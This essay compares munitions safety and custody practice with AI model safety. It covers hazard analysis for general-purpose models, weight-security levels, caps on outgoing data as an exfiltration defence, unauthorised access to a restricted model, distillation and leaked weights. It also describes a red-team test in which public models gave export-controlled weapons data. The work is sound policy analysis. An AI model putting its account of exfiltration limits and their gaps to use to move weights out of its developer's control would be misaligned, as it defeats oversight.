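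*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, such as the road layouts and speed limits that a self-driving car has to handle. Work on the most advanced AI models typically looks at the model apart from any specific application. MIL-STD-882E takes the traditional approach, so an engineer who applied it strictly might agree with Narayanan and Kapoor and decline to rate a model on its own.

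Narayanan and Kapoor want to put most of the effort into downstream defences, which protect the places where an attacker uses a model's output. Against phishing, these include email filters and browsers that block malicious sites. Against biological weapons, they propose screening purchases of dangerous materials and equipment in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think policies that rely on keeping models scarce are brittle, because a society that neglected its other defences is exposed if someone leaks the weights or the safeguards fail. Such policies can also take models away from defenders. Google, for example, has added language models to the software it uses to search open-source programs for flaws.

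Narayanan and Kapoor do leave some safety work to model developers. They think models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context. They also see a possible advantage in hosted models, because a company can learn much more from hundreds of past requests from one account than from a single request. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the dispute is largely about emphasis.

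The phishing example is less convincing for newer models. In 2024, the attacker's own software usually tied the steps of an attack together, and the model received only fragments. An agent that carries out a whole attack has access to the target, the stolen passwords and the goal. It may still lack the context to distinguish a criminal from a security tester who has permission. But a developer can train a model not to attack networks without evidence of permission, while leaving it able to write emails.

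Timing is a bigger difficulty. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive unless that changed. The entrepreneur Steve Blank writes in *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) that Mythos favours attackers, at least for now. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports giving defenders AI but warns that the danger may grow faster than anyone can distribute defences. A large bank might use a new model to check its code the week it is released, while a small water company may have nobody who can install the repairs.

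Biology poses a different problem for downstream defences. Anthropic found significant uplift for well-resourced groups, which may be the best able to get around a supplier's checks.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify restrictions on what companies can release. They acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. They also say that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. If this continues, they expect policymakers to be forced into restrictions that are more onerous and less effective. Their position is therefore stronger as advice about where to spend money over several years than as guidance for an official who must decide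 this month whether a company may release a model, when most of the likely targets are still unprotected. A temporary limit on access could help that official if someone uses the time to fix the targets.

### The cost of withholding a useful tool

An army that stores a shell pays for a building, guards and inspections, but it gives up very little use of the shell, because it doesn't need most of its ammunition on most days and the shell will still be available in a war. When a munitions officer is unsure whether an item is safe to issue, the officer can usually keep it in the magazine with little loss to the army.

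Each day a developer withholds a model, legitimate users lose the benefit of using it. A model also loses value faster than a shell does. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the leading models, a model held back for a year may have little advantage over them when it comes out.

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*. IDSA, an Indian defence institute outside the group with access, says in *The Making of a Mythos* that the arrangement creates an asymmetry, and urges India to update or replace old systems in its critical infrastructure. Organisations without access have the same flaws to fix as those with it, but have to find them with weaker tools.

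A government order can abruptly cut off access to a general-purpose model. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce reportedly told Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not cut off only those users, because many of its staff working on the models were not US citizens. According to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, the order amounted to telling the company to switch off its latest product. After negotiations, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, which has more safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved partners on stricter terms.

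The eventual arrangement shows that a developer can withhold some of a model's abilities and still release the rest. A translator may lose nothing by using the version with more safeguards. Those safeguards mainly hinder people whose legitimate work resembles the misuse, such as security staff looking for flaws in a hospital's network. Stout argues that restrictions on open-weight models would also hurt defenders, because a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices. He thinks models that run locally may be the only affordable way to detect phishing and review security logs on that scale. Those are fairly modest tasks, so this is a better argument for keeping ordinary open-weight models legal than for publishing the weights of a model like Astra.

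An army bears the burden of locking up its own shells, but when a developer withholds a model, much of the burden falls on people who had no part in the decision. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) argue that a technology that can find thousands of exploitable flaws should not be governed "solely by the internal judgment of its creators". Their objection applies to a company's decision to release a model as well as to withhold it, so it supports giving outsiders a say more than it supports open access.

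## Fixed purpose and open-ended capability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can call a model safe without knowing how people will use it, which is close to what safety engineers have long believed about software. Some of those engineers have tried to apply MIL-STD-882E, or similar methods, to AI. They think the engineering behind munitions safety is sound, but that it can't be applied to a general-purpose model until someone specifies what the model is for. Their position is awkward both for people who want to apply munitions rules to models and for developers who want one safety assessment to cover every use.

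### Function, environment and probability

An analyst can use an artillery shell's function to decide which explosions are failures. The shell's environment, in magazines, on trucks and beside guns, helps the analyst identify possible causes, such as fire, bullets and rough handling. The analyst also uses the function and environment to choose a unit for each probability, such as explosions per shell per year in storage.

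For a model that accepts any request, the chance that a request leads to harm is a sum over all the uses people might make of it:

P(harm) = Σ P(use) × P(harm, given that use)

Testers can estimate the second factor for the uses they think of testing. The first factor depends on what people will ask for, and the sum includes uses that nobody has thought of. Suppose a developer has thoroughly tested the uses that make up 99% of requests. Without more information, an analyst can say only that the other 1% add between zero and one percentage point to the chance of harm. That upper limit is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million ceiling for "Improbable" in the munitions matrix.

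The list of hazards is also open-ended. The danger of an output depends on its use, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, so an analyst would have to reconsider every output for each purpose someone might have.

The difference between fixed purpose and open-ended capability can be overstated. Shops sell kitchen knives without listing every possible use, and insurers can price the risk from past injuries. The developer of a hosted model could similarly use records of requests to estimate the risk of common harms that happen at a steady rate. But past records are much less useful for a disaster that has never happened. They are also a poor guide to a new model, because a new ability may attract people who had no reason to use the old model.

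### The Codex worksheet

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe their early attempt at OpenAI to adapt the military method to Codex, a language model trained further on public computer code. They began by testing what Codex could do, because a risk assessment normally relies on knowing a system's abilities and ways of failing, and nobody fully understood those of Codex. They admit this order "may seem counter-intuitive". Codex could keep track of relationships among two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It couldn't correctly write code in which several processes had to run at once, or handle specifications for a whole system, such as an aircraft.

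Next they rewrote the severity scale, because the usual definitions had no place for some of the harms a language model can cause. They defined four kinds of loss: direct harm; incitement, manipulation or radicalisation; discrimination; and errors of judgement with serious consequences. They kept the five probability levels but often had no numbers to put behind them, so they used the results of the ability tests to inform their estimates. Their published examples include these:

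| Hazard | Rating | Controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps states or others build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E | Limits on request rates and on generating nested functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that treats some groups unfairly | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, better data | 2C |
| Codex adds new bugs to code that already has bugs | 2B | Security tools, further training, documentation | 2C |

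Under this scheme, a rating of 2B is unacceptable, and the company should stop operations and fix the problem at once. At 2C, senior management decides whether to accept the risk. Both 1E and 3E are acceptable with management review, so the controls on weapons work changed the rating from 1E to 3E but not the decision. The lower severity is also strange, because limiting how fast someone can request code might make a weapon harder to finish but doesn't make the finished weapon less deadly. A munitions analyst would normally expect such a control to lower the probability, which was already rated Improbable.

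The weapons entry got a low probability because Codex was not good enough to help much. Khlaaf and colleagues expected this to change as the model advanced, so they called for continuous testing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, also limits its hazard analysis to the specific models it describes. A rating like this no longer holds once a better model arrives, so it would be useless for the models that solved Zero Energy.

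The entry also covers intentional harm, which MIL-STD-882E does not count as a mishap. Heidy Khlaaf, the lead author, has since defended counting it. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, she criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe if it does what they intended. She argues that safety engineers have to consider harm to others from the intended function as well as from failures. She recommends MIL-STD-882E as a base for AI risk assessment, but using it that way would require dropping its restriction to unintentional harm.

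Khlaaf also criticises the Codex analysis, saying that it is unclear how anyone would carry it out across many applications and that its sources of hazard, such as "Application" and "System Design", are too general to guide a systematic search. She reuses its severity categories, so her complaint is mainly about scope.

### A separate assessment for each use

Khlaaf's remedy is the operational design domain, a written description of the conditions and uses for which engineers design a system. The idea comes from automated driving. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow, so its makers have to state where and in what conditions it should operate. General-purpose models have no such description, and Khlaaf says this makes assessing their risk "intractable" because they have so many applications.

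She proposes describing an AI system's domain under five headings:

- **Application.** This is the field of use, such as health, law or defence. A model that people will use in several fields needs a risk assessment for each intended use.
- **Users and agents.** These include the people who operate the system, supply its data or are affected by its decisions. If a developer relies on a "human in the loop", the assessor has to say what that person is there to do.
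- **Vector.** This is the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as a sensor, the training data or the user interface.
- **Protected characteristics.** Race, disability, age and similar traits have their own heading because harm from AI often falls unevenly.
- **Assets.** These are things the organisation could lose or expose, including data, computing equipment, money and staff.

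One of her examples is a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. If its training images include too few people with darker skin, it may miss their cancers. The application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. With those details, an assessor knows to test the program on photographs of people with darker skin.

The headings also show why the assessor has to fix the application first. Khlaaf's baseline lists contain 17 fields of application, 16 roles for people and seven kinds of asset, which makes 1,904 combinations before the assessor considers vectors or protected characteristics. Fixing the application cuts that to 112. Many of these will be trivial, but a team could work through them.

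Khlaaf compares evaluating general-purpose models with type certification in aviation. Regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She therefore rejects the idea that assessors must first work out how to evaluate a general-purpose model for every conceivable task.

The comparison supports assessing AI products one at a time, but it is less helpful for assessing what the underlying model can do. Passengers cannot change an airliner's function by asking, whereas a model approved for reading X-rays may still be able to write attack code when a user asks. Type certification also doesn't stop hijackers. Aviation handles hijacking through separate security rules, much as armed forces separate accident prevention from guarding munitions.

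An operational design domain also makes the list of hazards manageable by stating a use, but it gives little information about their probabilities, which still have to be measured. Khlaaf rates the skin-cancer entry 2B, but says that working out likelihoods is beyond the scope of her paper.

### What happens when analysts choose a use

Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, doesn't need probabilities. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a boundary around the part of the system that someone can control. They then map who or what controls each process, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause them. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies the method to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin doser and text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards.

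The two medical systems had clear functions, and the worst losses were easy to name: the death or injury of a baby or a diabetic patient. The image tools had open-ended uses. Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they drew it around making and publishing a particular output, such as a storyboard. They could then examine the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. The method worked on the general tool once they had chosen a use for it.

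The sepsis case shows that a model's function can change while the model stays the same. The system gives advice if doctors are free to ignore its alerts, but it partly controls treatment if the hospital requires them to act on those alerts. A false alarm is then a different kind of hazard.

Rismani and colleagues studied only three cases, chosen partly because they could work closely with the teams involved, and none was an AI agent. They acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' judgement. They also had to add a kind of scenario that the method does not usually include, in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. This is probably the most important addition for the models in AISI's tests.

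Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, one of the three researchers, takes the argument furthest. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. He follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in treating safety as a property of a whole system, including its users and their working rules, so the reliability of one part does not determine whether the system is safe. Accurate facial recognition can still do harm when a persecutor uses it, while an unreliable weather forecast can be safe enough for pilots because they have training and live measurements to fall back on.

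Dobbe also borrows Leveson's "curse of flexibility". Software isn't limited by physical materials, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the software should do. He sees generative AI as the extreme case. For many safety-critical jobs, he would prefer a simpler model that engineers can analyse.

He shows that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe in isolation, but a system containing one may still be safe, as his weather example suggests. His advice makes sense for a hospital choosing its own software, but it doesn't protect the hospital from an outside attacker, who will use whichever model is best at breaking in.

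### The same model in a workshop and on the open internet

Suppose an army workshop uses a model to summarise each day's truck maintenance logs for a supervisor. Separate software feeds the model only log entries, gives it no tools or network connection, and shows the summary on one screen. The numbers that follow are invented.

The main hazard is that a summary leaves out a brake fault. The mishap is a crash, and its severity is Catastrophic because someone could die. To estimate the probability, the workshop runs the model on 1,000 old entries that report serious faults, and the model leaves the fault out of four summaries. If the workshop records 500 serious faults a year, it should expect about two omissions a year. If a final inspection catches 95% of them, a truck with an omitted fault will get back on the road about once in ten years.

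Four omissions are a small sample, so the true omission rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to two and a half times the estimate. Even so, an official can accept or reject the estimated rate, or ask for a fix, such as software that copies every entry about brakes straight into the summary.

If the developer opens the same model to any request, most of this information disappears:

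| | Confined to maintenance logs | Open to any request |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Summarise the day's entries | Whatever the user asks for |
| Readers of the output | One supervisor | Anyone, for any purpose |
| Main hazard | A missing brake fault | Different for each use |
| Evidence on probability | Omissions in old logs, yearly faults, inspection results | Results on selected tests, with no reliable forecast of uses |
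| Possible fix | Copy brake entries straight through | Safeguards that have to work across every subject |

Missing a brake fault is still a hazard of the open model, but nobody knows how many users will paste in brake reports or whether anyone will inspect their trucks afterwards.

MIL-STD-882E partly makes up for missing software probabilities by rating how much control the software has. That works for the workshop, where the summary would rate near the bottom of the scale because the model can affect the truck only through a supervisor and an inspector. The open model has no single rating because its control ranges from almost none when it writes a birthday poem to a great deal when someone connects it to the pumps at a waterworks.

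Confining the model does not remove its other abilities. If the only restriction is an instruction to summarise logs, a technician could type a request for attack code into a log entry and perhaps read the answer in the summary. The surrounding software has to enforce the limit, for example by allowing only a vehicle number, a date and a fault from a fixed list. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without that software. The workshop's analysis can therefore support a decision to use the summariser without showing that the model inside is harmless.

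### Weapons data on request

A test by the Law Reform Institute shows how far a publicly available model's uses can extend beyond the ordinary. The institute worked with an expert who had done analyses for the State Department office that decides which items fall under US arms export rules. They tested whether publicly available models from four leading US developers would produce information that those rules control. They used no jailbreaks, only straightforward questions about several categories of the US Munitions List, the official list of controlled defence articles. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category, according to *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article by people involved in the test.

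The result is a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check whether the information was accurate, and the institute has kept the categories secret to avoid helping people get round the rules. That is sensible, but outsiders can't judge how dangerous the answers were. The finding also depends on a legal judgement, because information already in the public domain is generally exempt, although a model may combine scattered public facts into something that isn't exempt. As the article describes it, the test measured answers against the legal definition, so it gives little evidence of how much the models would add to what an engineer could find in a technical library. A determined user with jailbreaks might well get more from the models, though.

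Even with those limits, the test is a problem for anyone who hopes to control models by their purpose. A missile company knows which drawings describe missile parts and can apply for a licence before sending them. Export control lists identify items by technical specification, and officials can also control unlisted items because of their end use or end user, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. A model that answers any question may produce a controlled design for one user and a school essay for the next, so officials have no single end use to assess in advance. Just Security adds that an expert can take hours to decide whether information is controlled, while blocking every subject the rules touch would make the models much less useful for legitimate research and engineering.

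### Listing outcomes instead of uses

Developers can draw up a finite list of hazards without listing the model's uses. They choose a few catastrophic outcomes, work out what a model would have to do to cause each one, and test for those abilities. Capability thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 work roughly like this.

Safety engineers often start with outcomes themselves, so they cannot easily object to others doing so. Rismani and colleagues began by listing losses, and the Codex analysis defined four. Starting with outcomes can also reveal hazards that a list of intended uses would miss. An ordinary product description for Astra would not include breaking into a hardened network without help, but OpenAI tested for that ability because of its threshold.

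After naming a loss, safety engineers trace how it could happen in a particular system, whereas a capability threshold mainly establishes what the model can do. In terms of the munitions matrix, the developer knows the severity row, Catastrophic, but not the probability column. Risk levels in that row range from High to Medium, so the probability could change who has to accept the risk.

Testing a model's ability is a reasonable substitute for estimating the probability of harm when the model lacks that ability. If a model can't help build a missile, as Codex mostly couldn't, the chance that someone builds one with its help is close to zero. If a model can help, the test gives much less information about how many people will try to use it that way, how many will get past the safeguards and how many will succeed. Capability thresholds are therefore more useful for clearing weak models than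 for measuring the risk from strong ones.

They also cover only the outcomes that someone chose to include. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from military surveillance and targeting. It cites Lavender and Gospel, AI systems that have contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza. Those systems are not general-purpose models, but defence contractors have begun to offer products for similar work, including one that writes targeting reports from public sources. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, says that evaluators of military AI must look at specific uses and contexts.

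Khlaaf and her co-authors described the weapons fears as hypothetical, which was easier to defend in 2024 than it is after Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. Their complaint about omissions still holds, and adding "mass surveillance" to the list would not fully answer it. A test can look for the rare abilities needed to design a new pathogen, but sorting through people's messages and movements mostly takes reading and cross-referencing, which almost any useful model can do. A threshold low enough to cover that ability would cover nearly every model, so an assessor has to ask who is using the model and on whose data.

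Smaller harms are the other large omission from a list limited to catastrophes. In the Codex examples, the analysts gave their most urgent rating, which called for an immediate stop, to unfair code and added bugs. Such a list would have dropped both and kept the weapons entry, which the analysts considered acceptable with review. It would also omit the missing brake fault, although that fault could kill someone.

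A developer can keep a list of catastrophic outcomes without knowing its customers, and a workshop needs no knowledge of pathogens to analyse its own summariser. But many people use a general-purpose model directly, with no workshop or hospital in between. If someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together and gets a wrong answer, the harm is too small for the developer's thresholds, and no other organisation may have analysed that use.

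## Physical custody and copying

A developer can't analyse every use of a general-purpose model in advance, but it can try to control who holds the model. Armed forces do the same with munitions. A storekeeper doesn't have to predict what a thief would do with a missile if the missile never leaves the store. A model's files are harder to guard, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

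### Categories and counts

The Department of Defense's manual on arms security, which the Department of the Air Force reissued with its own additions in June 2025, sorts most items into categories by score. An official rates the item from 1 to 4 on each of four scales: how useful it would be to criminals or terrorists, how much harm it could do, how easily someone could use it as it is, and how easily someone could carry it. Low scores mean high risk. A total of 4 or 5 puts the item in Category II, 6 to 8 in Category III and 9 to 12 in Category IV. The manual defines Category I separately, for missiles such as the Stinger.

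A hand grenade would presumably score 1 on every scale, and the manual lists it in Category II. If the grenade were too heavy to move without lifting equipment, its carrying score would rise to 4 and its total to 7, putting it in Category III, so weight in effect partly substitutes for guards.

A unit that holds Category I missiles or firearms must count all of them every month by serial number. Bases count theirs twice a year and depots once a year. For sealed crates, the counters may rely on the number marked on the outside unless they see signs of tampering. The manual advises against having a unit's own armourers do the counting, and against having the same person do it two months in a row. When the keys to a unit's arms store change hands, the old and new keyholders both count the contents.

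If a count comes up short, nobody may write the loss off as a paperwork error until an investigation has ruled out theft. This is probably the most important rule, since a count is of little use if the storekeeper can explain away a shortage. Contractors have 72 hours to report a theft or loss.

American officials also count some weapons after giving or selling them to other countries. The Department of Defense's Golden Sentry programme applies stricter checks, called enhanced end-use monitoring, to items that contain sensitive technology, are easy for thieves to divert, or could have especially serious consequences if misused. These include Stinger and Javelin missiles and portable night-vision devices. Officials inspect the recipient's storage sites and check every item by serial number, first within 90 days of its arrival and then every year.

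### The record of the counts

The war in Ukraine made these rules hard to follow. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the US embassy in Kyiv closed, and American staff could not do the required counts. In July they began checking some weapons at transit points in neighbouring countries, and by October they had resumed limited counts inside Ukraine. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that on 2 June 2023, counts were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of weapons under enhanced monitoring, or 59%. The inspectors blamed too few staff at the transit points, limits on travel inside Ukraine, poor checks on the central database and the lack of any wartime procedure until December 2022.

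A weapon whose count is overdue is not necessarily missing. The inspectors did not investigate whether weapons had been diverted, so their figures describe only the checks and give no estimate of theft. The overdue share also fell from 60% of items to 12% between June 2023 and May 2024, even though the value of the monitored weapons rose to $2.61 billion, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024).

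Part of the improvement came from letting Ukrainian forces count the weapons themselves and report the results. This is sensible in a war, but it means the United States relies on Ukraine to say whether it still has the weapons. Custody was weakest for weapons that had changed hands more than once, and the database had no inventory data for 30% of the monitored items that other countries had passed on to Ukraine.

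The record inside the US armed forces is better, although they have been reluctant to discuss it. In *Some stolen US military guns used in violent crimes* (2021), the Associated Press counted at least 1,900 military firearms lost or stolen during the 2010s. This count is too low because some services withheld information. Internal Army memos put losses at 1,303 rifles and handguns between 2013 and 2019, though the Army said this total might include duplicates and some combat losses.

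Responding to a count of 1,900 military firearms lost in ten years, a Pentagon spokesman said the armed forces could account for 99.999% of their firearms in the previous year. The count implies a similar figure. The armed forces have about 4.5 million firearms, so they lost about 0.004% a year and could account for the other 99.996%.

In 2018, police in Albany, New York, recovered an Army pistol that they linked to four shootings. Army records placed it 600 miles away at Fort Bragg and had listed it as "in-transit" between two units for two years. Sailors on the USS Comstock had faked inventory reports, so investigators could not establish which day three pistols disappeared. The Associated Press reviewed 45 Navy and Marine Corps investigations into missing firearms. In 55% of them, investigators found neither a suspect nor the weapons.

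Explosives go missing too. The Associated Press' *Takeaways* (2021) lists hundreds, and possibly thousands, of armour-piercing grenades among the losses of the previous decade. The War Zone's *The U.S. Military Doesn’t Even Track How Many Weapons It Loses* describes a box of 32 grenade-launcher rounds stolen from an ammunition train in 2017. It turned up eight months later outside a house near Atlanta with 30 rounds inside. Investigators therefore knew that exactly two were missing, but they never found them.

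### What copying changes

Stolen munitions leave empty places in their box, so staff at an arms store who miss a theft in March can still notice it in April. Copying a model's weights leaves every authorised copy on its server, unchanged. To detect the theft, the developer needs records of who opened the file and how much data left the network. If those records don't show the copying, no later inspection of the storage will reveal it.

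A stolen model can also be used repeatedly, whereas a stolen Stinger missile can be fired only once. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it for as long as they have the hardware, and can give copies to other people without losing their own. Getting the hardware is a real obstacle for an amateur but a small one for a government or a well-funded criminal group, since a terabyte of weights fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

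Recovering a stolen rifle takes it away from the thief, but seizing a computer with stolen model weights on it may not, because police can't tell whether it held the only copy. For the same reason, a developer can't recall a stolen model, even if it knows who took it.

None of this applies in the same way to a model that stays on its developer's servers. How firmly an owner keeps control therefore depends a great deal on the form in which other people have the model:

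| Item | How the owner learns of a loss | Whether the owner can stop further use |
|---|---|---|
| Missile delivered to an ally | The next count, if the ally does it properly | Only by getting the missile back |
| Hosted model | Records of accounts and requests | Yes, by cutting off the user or the model |
| Stolen weights | Network monitoring, or a copy turning up elsewhere | No |
| Published weights | The owner gave them away | No |

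### File size and outgoing data

The size of a model gives its developer some of the protection that weight gives a missile. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time it takes to leave a building over a network depends on the speed of the connection:

| Speed of outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
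| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days |

A limit on outgoing data works somewhat like a high carrying score in the munitions manual. It doesn't prevent theft, but it makes a quick theft much harder. A night shift might miss a two-hour transfer, but one that runs for more than eleven days gives the developer far more time to notice the unusual traffic and stop it.

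A limit on how fast data can leave the servers is practical because text is tiny compared with model weights. A group of servers that answers 1,000 people at once, sending each of them 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, would send 0.2 megabytes per second, well under a cap of one megabyte per second. A company with a million simultaneous users would send 200 megabytes per second, enough to carry a terabyte in under an hour and a half, so it would need a separate cap on each group of servers. A service that produces video would need much looser caps. Small models also get less protection. At one megabyte per second, copying the largest Llama 2 model, which is 140 gigabytes, would take only about 39 hours.

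Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes controls on data leaving the systems that hold the company's model weights, and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The two-person rule addresses the same danger as the munitions-safety advice against letting armourers count their own stock.

Network limits do not protect physical storage, so the buildings still need locks, guards and searches. Munitions practice could probably be applied, with very little change, to the rooms that hold the model weights.

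### Security levels for weights

The best-known scheme for protecting weights comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
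| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The munitions manual rates items by how dangerous and portable they are, then prescribes locks, alarms and patrols to match. The RAND security levels rate how well a model is protected but don't specify which models need which level, so a developer can announce that it has reached SL3 without having shown that SL3 is enough. Somebody would still have to decide that a model able to break into hardened networks needs, say, SL4, much as the manual requires the strictest storage for Stinger missiles.

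Nevo and colleagues thought that the top security level was out of reach in 2024 and that developers would need help from national security agencies to get there. Armed forces face the same sort of attackers, but their job is easier because they can leave most of their missiles sealed in crates until a war. A developer earns money from a model only while it is running, so the developer has to load the weights onto many servers and let engineers maintain those servers. RAND recommended keeping the copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, which is good advice but conflicts with serving millions of customers quickly.

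### Access to Mythos Preview

A developer has more control over a hosted model than a supplier has over a munition after delivery. Once a Javelin reaches Ukraine, American officials can ask to see it but can't stop a soldier from firing it. A developer can cut off one account or an entire model within hours, as the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models showed.

The weak point is unauthorised access. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited the model to about a dozen launch partners and some 40 other organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online chat had been using it since that day. The access involved an outside supplier's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its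 core systems or spread beyond the supplier's.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the launch, but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Despite the title, neither account claims that the group obtained the weights. Without the weights, the group could not run the model if Anthropic closed off its access.

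The incident raises a more serious concern about detection. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorised access", so the company may have learned of it from journalists, as the Army learned about its pistol from the Albany police. A developer can count approved accounts and look for unusual requests, but these checks may miss someone who uses a legitimate route without permission. The closest equivalent in munitions is a soldier who borrows a rifle at night and returns it before the morning count.

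David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. That is a fair criticism, but with a shorter list, fewer organisations could have used the model to fix flaws in their software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws.

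A user who is cut off also keeps everything the model has already produced for them. If the group had asked for a working attack program and saved it, Anthropic could not have taken it back. In this respect, a hosted model is more like an arms factory than a single weapon, because closing the factory doesn't disable the shells that customers have already taken away.

### Distillation

Users of a hosted model can also copy some of its abilities without access to its weights. They can do this through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs so that it learns to give similar answers. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distillation becomes a custody problem when a competitor does it against the owner's wishes.

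In an early demonstration in March 2023, Stanford University researchers collected 52,000 example answers from an OpenAI model and used them to train Alpaca, which was based on a small model from Meta. They spent less than $600 and reported that Alpaca behaved much like the OpenAI model in a preliminary comparison. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, tested models made this way more carefully. The models had learned the original's confident style, which impressed human raters, but had gained little ability on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

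That result was reassuring for owners, but later work weakened it. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that its much larger R1 model had worked through. The small models became far better at mathematics. DeepSeek was copying its own model, with full access to the reasoning, so an outsider might get weaker results. Even so, distillation can transfer more than style when the examples show how to solve a problem.

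In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies and outsiders can't check its records, so the figures are an allegation. If the figures are right, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer.

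A cap on outgoing data would do almost nothing to prevent distillation. If each exchange contained 4,000 bytes of answers, 16 million exchanges would total 64 gigabytes, about 6% of the size of the one-terabyte model. The developer would also have sent all of it deliberately, as ordinary replies. A developer therefore has to recognise suspicious customers, withhold the model's detailed reasoning or accept that some copying will happen.

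Munitions can also be copied. In 1958, an American Sidewinder missile hit a Chinese fighter over the Taiwan Strait without exploding. The Soviet Union obtained the missile and built its own version, the K-13. Doing so took years and a factory, and each K-13 still required steel and labour. Distilling an AI model also takes money and skill, but the resulting model can then be copied at almost no cost.

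### Stolen code

The weights of an important model have already leaked at least once. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't find them all. The harm was probably small because LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so the leak is better evidence of how quickly a developer can lose custody of a model than of what a thief could do with a dangerous one.

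Stolen exploits are a better guide to the possible damage. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency exploit for Microsoft Windows. A month later, attackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts.

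The NSA still had its own copy, and searching its servers could not have recovered the other one. Discovering the loss still helped, because the agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March, before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The patch protected computers from EternalBlue, but many owners, including hospitals, had not installed it.

A dangerous model would be harder to neutralise in this way. EternalBlue depended on one flaw, so a single patch made it useless against any machine with that patch. A stolen copy of GPT-6 Astra could look for new flaws after defenders had fixed the old ones. Defenders could still use their own models to find flaws first, but no single patch would make the stolen copy useless.

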